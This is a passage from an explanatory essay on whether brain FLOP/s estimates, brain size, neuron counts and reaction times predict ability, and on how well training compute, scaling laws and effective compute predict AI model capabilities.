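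A production function could help rule out some extreme estimates. Suppose someone proposes that the brain performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s with only the modest communication in Christiano's figures. Carlsmith notes the objection that evolution would have done better to devote some of the energy and space used for computation to communication. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on how much energy and space neurons need to compute. If they need very little, the lopsided design might be the best one available.

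The function could also show that a machine needs less computation than the brain uses. In the example with equal exponents, performance depends on *C* multiplied by *T*, so a computer with 100 times the brain's communication could match a brain of 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This helps in estimating how much hardware would be enough, even if the computer and the brain have different ratios.

One of Carlsmith's three objections to reasoning from computers' ratios is that the best trade-off varies from task to task, which changes *a* and *b* in the formula. For example, Frontier does three times as much arithmetic per second as Fugaku on LINPACK, but Fugaku follows nearly seven times as many graph edges per second, so which machine is better depends on the task. Nobody has estimated *a* and *b* for reasoning or conversation.

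Christiano's second objection is that the ratio in computers has changed over time, with newer hardware doing more computation per unit of communication than traditional processors did. The supercomputer scores fit this, since the median ratio of communication to computation fell from 1.9 in AI Impacts' sample to 0.25 in the table for 2025. Anyone who applies a computer's ratio to the brain therefore has to say which year's computers the brain resembles, and there is no good reason to pick 2014.

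Third, evolution and human engineers face different constraints, which changes *p* and *q*. A neuron uses energy to send signals by pumping charged atoms across its membrane, while a chip uses energy to drive current through wires. There is no reason to expect these energy uses to be in the same proportion.

Supercomputers may not have the best balance even for their own work, because their buyers want one machine for many kinds of program and may also care about its place in the rankings. Carlsmith had not examined these approaches closely and gave their results little weight, but he thought they might be worth developing. The most useful next step would be to estimate the production function for particular tasks, for example by running the same AI model on machines with different amounts of communication.

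### When a borrowed ratio is meaningful

People borrow ratios successfully all the time. An adult's arm span is a good guide to their height, because the same growth lengthens both arms and legs. It would be absurd to use the human ratio to work out the length of an albatross from its wingspan. For a ratio between two hardware measures, five conditions separate the good cases from the bad ones:

1. The ratio is stable across designs that differ from one another at least as much as the known systems differ from the target.
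2. Someone knows why it is stable.
3. The same cause operates in the target.
4. The units and tasks match, so that both numbers mean the same thing in the target as in the systems that supplied the ratio.
5. The conversion gives the right answer in a similar case where people already know it.

The second and third conditions matter most when the target is unusual. If the ratio happens to be stable in a sample, we can't tell how far outside the sample it will hold.

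A conversion between two similar computers meets all five. El Capitan in California and HPC7, owned by the Italian energy company Eni, have the same processors and the same type of network. TOP500 (2026) gives both machines' scores on LINPACK and on the data-heavy HPCG benchmark. El Capitan's HPCG score is 0.96 per cent of its LINPACK score. Applying that ratio to HPC7's LINPACK score of 571.5 petaflop/s predicts an HPCG score of 5.5 petaflop/s. Its actual score is 5.95, so the prediction is about 8 per cent too low.

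The prediction works because both machines consist of many copies of the same unit, and adding units raises both scores. El Capitan has 3.3 times as many cores as HPC7, and scores 3.2 times as high on LINPACK and 2.9 times as high on HPCG. One would expect the slightly smaller gain on HPCG if communication gets harder as machines grow. Each benchmark is also the same test, in the same units, on both machines.

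El Capitan's ratio gives wrong estimates for supercomputers with other designs, even though they run identical tests. It gives 4.3 petaflop/s for Fugaku, which scores 16, nearly four times as much. For Aurora it gives 9.7, but Aurora scores 5.6.

The brain meets none of these conditions well. The ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s varies 21-fold among the computers in the table, and a brain differs from any of them far more than they differ from one another. The ratios for AI Impacts' eight machines agree, plausibly because many of the machines shared the Blue Gene/Q design, but the brain does not share that design.

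The units and tasks don't match either. A computer's two scores are its best speeds on two different tests, run separately. According to RIKEN (2025), the Japanese institute that operates Fugaku, the graph score is a harmonic mean over 64 trials, which gives extra weight to slow ones. A machine does almost no floating-point arithmetic while it runs those searches. The ratio therefore compares two things the machine can do, whereas the brain's TEPS figure is only a count of signals during ordinary activity.

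The fifth condition can be checked against the V100, whose speed in FLOP/s is known. A server with one V100 scored 3.2 × 10¹¹ TEPS on the benchmark. Dividing by AI Impacts' median ratio gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the chip's 10¹⁴. The match is partly luck, because the 10¹⁴ figure is for low-precision arithmetic and the chip is more than ten times slower at the 64-bit arithmetic that LINPACK requires.

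The brain's TEPS score comes from counting signals, not from running the benchmark. Counting the V100's signals in the same way, with one transistor in a hundred active at each clock tick, gives 2 × 10¹⁷ TEPS. The same ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS converts that to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is a million times too high. The error for the brain may be smaller, but researchers would need to know what synapses compute to find out, and they could then estimate the brain's FLOP/s directly, without the ratio.

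The conversion does support one modest conclusion about supercomputers. A supercomputer that resembled those of 2014, and could follow as many edges per second as spikes cross synapses in the brain, would probably score between about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on LINPACK. Someone planning to simulate a brain on such a machine might find this estimate useful.

### From the converted figure to thinking

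The conversion doesn't support the fourth premise, because dividing by a constant adds no information. Suppose researchers could count the spikes crossing synapses in a hundred people and found that the totals correlated .20 with scores on a reasoning test. If they converted every total into FLOP/s, the correlation would still be .20.

The result also does not provide convergent evidence, in Campbell and Fiske's sense, for other estimates of the brain's FLOP/s. The converted range overlaps the top of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, but both start from synapse counts and firing rates, so the overlap is not agreement between independent methods.

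Ranking a brain against a computer by FLOP/s also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the same FLOP/s figure must represent the same amount of thinking in both. The conversion doesn't establish this. Even if a spike in the brain and an edge the computer follows in a graph were equivalent to the same amount of arithmetic, that amount might not correspond to the same amount of thinking in each.

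A reader's comment under AI Impacts' article explains why a high FLOP/s figure might mean very little. Simulating three large molecules surrounded by a couple of thousand smaller ones takes a very powerful computer, while an ordinary processor from the early 2000s can perfectly imitate a Z80, a simple chip found in many early home computers. Simulating the molecules takes far more FLOP/s than simulating the Z80, even though the Z80 can run a chess program and the molecules can't.

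## How well brain size, neuron counts and speed predict ability in people and animals

Researchers cannot measure a brain's FLOP/s, so they cannot check whether it predicts ability. But they can measure brain volume, neuron counts and reaction times, and separately test how well people or animals solve problems. Comparing these results shows how well physical measurements of a brain predict ability.

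### Brain volume and intelligence scores

Scientists have suspected since the early 1800s that people with bigger brains are more intelligent, but they had to estimate brain size from the outside of the head until magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) let them measure the brain itself. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first published MRI study, from 1991, found a correlation of .51 between brain volume and intelligence scores among 40 college students. Squaring .51 gives .26, so brain volume would account for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

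With only 40 people, chance can easily shift a correlation by .15, and larger studies found weaker relations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) is the largest meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), with 194 samples and more than 26,000 people. The average correlation was .23, or .24 in healthy people. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in healthy people's scores (.24² = .058).

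Earlier meta-analyses had reached different average correlations between brain size and intelligence, from .24 to .33, partly because they included different samples. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore recalculated the average in hundreds of reasonable ways. The results ranged from .10 to .37, but three quarters were no higher than .26. The researchers also found signs that selective reporting had somewhat inflated the average.

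Nave and colleagues registered their plan before the analysis to guard against selective reporting. They used data from 13,608 adults in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and controlled for age, sex, height and social position. Brain size had a correlation of .19 with cognitive performance, which accounted for 3.6 per cent of the variation, and .12 with educational attainment, which accounted for 1.4 per cent.

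A poor intelligence test can make the correlation between brain size and intelligence look weaker than it is. Nave and colleagues relied on one short test, and *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* notes that other researchers have doubted whether that test is a valid measure of reasoning on its own. A later analysis of 18,426 Biobank participants found a correlation of .276, according to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. In Pietschnig and colleagues' data, the correlation in healthy people was .31 for tests they rated excellent measures of general ability and .19 for those they rated good. Even a correlation of .31 accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in intelligence scores.

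A correlation of .24 between brain volume and IQ is of little use for predicting an individual's IQ. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. For someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, the best guess is an IQ of 103.6. Knowing the person's brain volume reduces the typical error of the guess from 15 points to 14.6. If you picked two people at random, the one with the bigger brain would have the higher IQ about 58 per cent of the time.

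The correlation between brain size and intelligence among individuals also doesn't predict the difference between the sexes. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, but the review finds little or no difference in average intelligence. A correlation of .24 would predict a gap of 3.6 IQ points for each standard deviation of difference in brain size. The review suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections compensate for the difference in size. Brain volume therefore lacks measurement invariance even between men and women, because the same volume predicts different levels of intelligence in each.

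### Reaction time

Reaction time predicts intelligence scores better than brain volume does. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, tested 2,196 people from the Glasgow area in three age groups. In the simple reaction time test, people pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared on a screen. In the four-choice test, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit shown. They also took a 65-question test of verbal and numerical reasoning. People who reacted faster tended to score higher, so the correlations between reaction time and score are negative.

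| Age group | Simple reaction time | Four-choice reaction time | Variation in scores that four-choice time accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −.27 | −.44 | 19% |
| 50 | −.30 | −.47 | 22% |
| 69 | −.32 | −.53 | 28% |
| All three combined | −.36 | −.58 | 34% |

The correlation is stronger when the age groups are combined than within any one group, partly because the groups differ in both speed and test score. The 30-year-olds averaged 539 milliseconds in the four-choice task and answered 39 questions correctly, while the 69-year-olds averaged 729 milliseconds and answered 28. When Der and Deary adjusted for age, the four-choice correlation weakened from −.58 to −.49.

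The reasoning test had a ten-minute limit, so working quickly directly raised people's scores. Some of the correlation may come from that shared method, a problem that Campbell and Fiske's table of correlations was designed to expose. Results from tests without a time limit support this concern. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that more intelligent people were faster only on simple tests. On hard problems that took seconds or minutes to solve, they took longer than other people to reach the right answer.

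### Self-control in 36 species

Brain size varies far more between species than between people, so comparing species might reveal a stronger relation between size and ability. In the best-known attempt, a 2014 study, the anthropologist Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both tasks.

In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. The animal failed if it searched the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the side of the tube.

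Species with the largest absolute brain size generally did best, and social group size was not a strong predictor. The study tested 567 animals but compared only 36 species, and related species are not independent cases. Chimpanzees and gorillas, for example, may both do well because they inherited the same abilities from a common ancestor.

The relation also depended on which mammals the researchers looked at. A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates*, points out that MacLean and colleagues found a significant correlation with brain size among anthropoids (monkeys and apes, including humans) but not among other mammals. The *p*-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relation, was below .01 for anthropoids and .71 for other mammals. Anthropoids were also the only group to score clearly above the one in three expected from guessing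 in the A-not-B task. The reanalysis concludes that this kind of self-control is unique to anthropoids. That conclusion is hard to defend for birds, because the reanalysis had data on very few bird species and some birds do extremely well on the cylinder task.

*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that all three birds did as well as great apes, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Brain volume did predict success among the birds tested, but it was misleading when birds were compared with apes. It can also mislead among birds. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that the great tit also did very well, though its brain is much smaller than a crow's.

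Researchers also disagree about what the cylinder task measures. An animal passes if it holds back one useless movement. Self-control more often means the more demanding ability to turn down a small reward now for a bigger one later. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a bigger reward but did badly on the cylinder task, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether the birds lack motor self-control or the task measures it poorly. Because the two measures rank parrots so differently, they are weak convergent evidence for a single ability, and brain size can hardly predict both rankings.

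### Counting neurons instead of weighing brains

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that brain size is the wrong thing to measure, because brains of similar weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. She showed this with a method she developed, which involves dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid, counting the cell nuclei in small samples, and estimating the total for the whole brain. Rodent species with larger brains tend to have larger, more sparsely packed neurons, while in primates the density stays about the same. Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2016 that parrots and songbirds, including crows, pack neurons even more tightly than primates do.

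| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex, or its equivalent in birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Capybara | 76 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

These counts make the crow family's results much less surprising. A raven has four times as many neurons in its equivalent of the cortex as a capybara has in its cortex, though the capybara, a large rodent, has a brain more than five times as heavy. In 2017 Herculano-Houzel compared such counts with MacLean and colleagues' scores and concluded that these neuron counts predicted self-control better than brain size did.

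Elephants show why she counts neurons in the cortex rather than the whole brain. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but about 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Focusing on the cortex is reasonable, since damage there impairs reasoning far more than damage to the cerebellum does. But this choice also puts humans back above elephants, so the theory needs testing on species that played no part in the choice.

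Whales could provide a test of whether the number of cortical neurons predicts ability across species. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel doubts estimates this high and expects whales to have far fewer cortical neurons than people. If the estimate is correct, either pilot whales have abilities that nobody has yet been able to test, or species cannot be ranked by ability using their number of cortical neurons.

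Neuron counts are more uncertain for extinct animals, because researchers have to infer them. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel used the size of *Tyrannosaurus rex*'s brain cavity and the neuron densities of living birds to estimate that its forebrain had about 3.3 billion neurons, as many as a baboon's. Kai Caspar and colleagues objected in 2024 that the brain probably filled much less of the cavity and may have been built more like a crocodile's, in which case the number could be as low as about 250 million. AI Impacts' conversion from TEPS to FLOP/s has a similar weakness, because it applies a ratio measured in computers to the brain.

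### Why a relation across species can disappear within one

Suppose three species have average brain weights of 10, 100 and 1,000 grams and average test scores of 40, 60 and 80 per cent. Across the species, a higher average brain weight always goes with a higher average score. Within each species, though, the individuals with the biggest brains might score no higher than the rest, and the three averages would not show this.

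Brain size varies between species for different reasons than it varies between individuals of one species. Species with large brains also tend to live longer, grow up more slowly and have different senses and diets, and any of these could affect a test score. Individuals of one species are much more alike in these respects, and one may have a bigger brain than another simply because it has a bigger body or larger brain cells.

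In 2015, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted brain cells in individual mice and found that mice with bigger brains did not have more neurons, even though rodent species with bigger brains do. Using the relation between species to estimate one mouse's neuron count from its brain weight would therefore give the wrong answer, and how clever the mouse is would still be a separate question.

### Ten bits per second

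Brain volume and neuron counts describe the brain's size. Researchers can measure its speed by how much information a person's behaviour carries per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so picking one of eight equally likely options conveys three bits. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from nearly a century of research and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second.

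Their main example is a typist who copies English at 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit on average, which gives 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

They also wanted to know whether slow fingers caused the limit, so they looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver first studies the cube and then does all the turning from memory. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes about 65 bits, and a record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds:

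65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits per second

Looking at the cube was therefore about as slow as typing, even though it required little movement.

The senses take in far more information than people express in behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone, a cell that detects colour in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. They call the ratio of sensory input to behaviour, roughly 100 million to one, perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

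The ratio depends on where one measures the input. Circuits in the retina compress the signal before it leaves the eye, and Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve's capacity at 100 million bits per second or less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites about 10 million bits per second for the human retina's output, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. With that figure, the ratio falls to a million to one.

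### Which figure is the brain's processing speed?

People who ask how fast the brain processes information could reasonably receive any of these answers:

| What the figure describes | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Signals from the cones of one eye | 1.6 billion |
| Output of the retina, scaled up from guinea pigs | 10 million |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speech, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards, world record | 18 |
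| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising binary digits, world record | 5 |
| Choosing which information to act on, in a laboratory task | 3 to 4 |

The last figure comes from *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016). The others, except the retina's output, come from Zheng and Meister.

None of these is the speed of the whole brain. The most serious published objection to the 10-bit figure comes from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. Xie and Alanwar report that the two neuroscientists accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought, but argue that it leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the neurons in the nervous system. The calculation does not count the work a typist's brain does to keep her upright and coordinate dozens of muscles.

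Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but their reply concerns what the brain learns from the senses, so it does not answer an objection about controlling muscles. For example, they calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes learned only about two bits from the change in their surroundings. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, suggests reconciling the two positions by treating the 10 bits as high-level choices, such as which face of the cube to turn next, while the body and lower-level nervous system work out the details. Jiang adds that the measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so they leave open whether a faster stream of thought exists inside.

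Bits per second also predict ability poorly. In Zheng and Meister's figures, an ordinary reader takes in several times as many bits per second as the world champion at memorising binary digits. A chess grandmaster who spends three minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, or about 0.03 bits per second, while a weak player who moves every few seconds produces bits at a far higher rate.

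No one can convert these output rates into the brain's FLOP/s. A computer might do a trillion operations to find out whether a large number is prime, but its yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A low rate of output is therefore compatible with almost any estimate of the brain's computing power.

### Extending a prediction to a system with a different design

A physical measure predicts ability best when the systems compared are alike in most other ways. The people in Der and Deary's study all had human brains, had grown up with language and could understand the questions. Among people that similar, a difference in reaction time may reflect something that also affects reasoning, such as brain health. When systems differ in design, the same difference in speed can have a completely different cause.

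Take the results for the 30-year-olds. Their scores had a standard deviation of 10 questions and their four-choice reaction times one of 72 milliseconds, so the straight line that best predicts score from speed has a slope of

−.44 × 10 ÷ 72 ≈ −0.061 questions per millisecond

A straight line fitted to people's reaction times and test scores predicts that someone who reacts 100 milliseconds faster than average will answer about six more questions correctly, which is a sensible prediction for a person in the age group tested. A simple electronic circuit could detect which of four digits is on the screen and press the matching button in one millisecond, 538 milliseconds faster than the average person. The same line predicts that the circuit would answer 72 questions correctly, but the test has only 65.

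## How well training compute predicts what AI models can do

Training compute predicts ability best among AI models that are alike in other ways, just as reaction time does among people. Many large language models are alike, since nearly all use the same basic design, called a transformer, and learn by predicting the next token of a text. When a developer trains a small model and a large one by the same method, the large one is very likely to be better. Compute is less reliable for comparing models from different developers or years, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute.

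### Compute and prediction error

The strongest evidence that training compute predicts what models can do comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate the size of a training run to how well the model predicts text. Researchers usually measure prediction error as cross-entropy loss. At each position in a test text, they record the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions.

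Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, cite a well-known scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. In slightly simpler notation, it is

*L* = *F* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵃ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *F* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find *F*, *A*, *B* and the two exponents by training several models and fitting the formula to their losses.

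The table shows the formula's predictions when *F* is 1.7, *A* and *B* are both 400, and the exponents are 0.34 and 0.28. These are round numbers for illustration. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Loss | Probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.13 | 12% |
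| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.92 | 15% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.81 | 16% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the loss above 1.7. Because the gains shrink predictably, a developer can train a few small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

The formula works within one family of models because the developer changes only the number of parameters and the amount of text, while keeping the design, training method and mixture of text the same. More parameters let a model store more patterns, and more text exposes it to rarer ones. The gains probably shrink because models learn common patterns first, and each rarer pattern improves fewer predictions. A different design or better text changes the formula's constants, so a formula fitted to one family can be wrong for another.

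### From prediction error to ability

Scaling laws of this kind predict loss, and predicting abilities such as solving equations or finding a bug in a program takes a further step. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as the best first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. Their argument relies on compute predicting loss and on the tendency of capability to improve as loss falls.

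Loss predicts a model's abilities less reliably than compute predicts loss, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The model has become much better at arithmetic, yet its loss falls by only 0.0045 (ln 90 ÷ 1,000). Another model could reduce its loss by the same amount by predicting commas slightly better.

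Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases. They stay near chance at first, then climb, then level off because they can't exceed 100 per cent. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, describes a modular arithmetic task on which small models appeared to have no ability, but accuracy began to rise suddenly once training runs passed about 10²² FLOP. Researchers disagree about how many such jumps are real, because some appear or disappear depending on the scoring method. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

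### How much of the difference compute explains

Mertens and colleagues compared compute directly with benchmark scores, without using loss. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and calculated each model's compute from its number of parameters and training tokens. They mainly measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. To turn the scores' S-shaped curve into a straight line, they converted the scores into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

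After adjusting for developer and release period, they found that ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. But compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. The developer explained another 14 per cent, and nearly half was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45 per cent.

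The 32 per cent figure may slightly understate how well compute predicts performance. Many of the models are altered versions of others, and Mertens and colleagues usually gave each version the token count of the model it came from. Compute can't explain why two versions score differently if the data list the same amount of compute for both.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, meaning among the highest-scoring models. They calculated this differently, taking the best model of the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and dividing each one's predicted score into parts due to compute, developer, period and the model itself. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2's predicted score and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. The growth in compute between the two more than accounted for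 the whole improvement. This is good evidence that huge training runs drove progress at the top, but it doesn't mean that knowing the compute of two leading models is enough to tell which is better. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute either, so the calculation uses an outside estimate. Without such estimates, compute remained the largest factor.

Compute also seemed to matter less among larger models, and policymakers worry mostly about the largest ones. For the smaller half of the major developers' models, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 1.10, enough to take a score from 50 to 75 per cent. For the larger half, it raised them by 0.47, enough to reach only 61 per cent.

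### Within a family, within a year and across years

Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put all the models on one scale. Their formula is

score = σ(*s* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is a model's capability, *D* a benchmark's difficulty, and *s* how sharply the benchmark separates good models from bad ones. The function σ produces the S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71 per cent of the variation on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation uses no information about compute, so a relation between the index and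 compute is an empirical finding.

Within a model family, the relation between training compute and capability looks strong. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share a training recipe. Ten times as much compute added between 0.28 and 0.46 units of capability. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, at its high setting, scored 2.65. Each line was fitted to only four models, and the researchers could not explain why the slope for the newest generation was much lower than the other two.

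Training compute predicts performance less exactly among models released within a year of each other. Mertens and colleagues grouped models into periods of nine to twelve months and, within each period, compared models from the same major developer. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If the average model with a certain amount of compute scored 50 per cent, models at the 90th and 10th percentiles with the same amount would score roughly 65 and 35 per cent.

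Over time, the same amount of training compute produces more capable models. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, though their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* shows the same trend on individual benchmarks, where recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with equal compute. That comparison leaves out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because their training compute is unknown.

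Ignoring gains from better methods overstates the effect of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, while frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year. If compute accounted for the whole rise, each tenfold increase would add 20 points. If better methods also reduced the compute required sixfold a year, effective compute would grow thirtyfold a year, and each tenfold increase would add only about 9.5 points.

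The index can also hide differences between abilities. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led on mathematics, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A single compute figure for each model can't predict both rankings. The size of an index point is also partly a matter of convention. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100.

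### What else makes a model more capable

Developers can improve a model in several ways that add little or nothing to its recorded training compute.

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less training compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. The first model to pass used about 10²³·¹ FLOP, and a later one, NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, used about 10²¹·⁴, a fiftyfold reduction. This overstates the saving, because NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, and the figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

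Training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. If the teacher's training were counted too, the total would be at least 103 per cent of the teacher's compute. Developers can also have a strong model write training text for a weaker one, and must then decide whether to count the strong model's compute as well.

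Reinforcement learning after pretraining can improve a model greatly for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 10 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition before this stage and 71 per cent after it. Epoch AI estimates that the stage used one fifth as much compute as pretraining.

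A model can also use more computation when answering. Writing 9,900 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer takes about 100 times as much computation as writing the answer alone, and none of this computation counts towards training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while o1 at its high setting scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI believes that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that its reasoning training added less than 10 per cent to the training compute. The 29-point gain reflects both that training and longer reasoning, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

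Tools and agent software add abilities without changing the model. A model with a calculator, a web browser or software for running and correcting its own code can do things it can't do in a plain conversation. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would give the same benefit as various improvements made after training, including tool use. A single improvement usually gave the same benefit as 5 to 30 times as much training compute, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

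OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, show that these methods can matter more than a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely had the smaller training run. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, while GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gap as large as a typical year of progress at the frontier. New reasoning techniques had let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model, probably because testing them on one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

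The comparison covers only the final training runs, though, and OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments. Epoch AI also expected the reversal to be temporary. Reinforcement learning had been such a small part of training that developers could expand it quickly without adding much to the total compute, but further expansion would soon make the whole run much larger. Even so, ranking the two models by training compute in 2025 would have put the less capable one first.

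### Effective compute

One way to rescue the prediction is to adjust compute for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If an old method needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain level and a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP, the efficiency gain is 5, and the new model's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that the gain grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, though much harder to measure. Some developers use effective compute in their safety policies.

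Researchers often estimate a model's efficiency gain from its performance. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores as well as an older one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A researcher concludes that the newer model's methods are four times as efficient and gives it an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the researcher calculated that figure from the model's score, the match between the two isn't evidence that effective compute predicts capability.

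Mertens and colleagues express the effects of release period, developer and individual model as multiples of compute, which makes them easy to compare. In their data, raw compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Multiplying each model's compute by all three effects would give an "effective compute" that explains 100 per cent, but it would do so even if the scores were random.

Estimates based on performance can also be very unstable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of an index of benchmark scores, and measures how fast that amount falls. One way of averaging across the levels gives the 60× rate in the title, while the median is 16×. Comparing some pairs of models gives absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's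 Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

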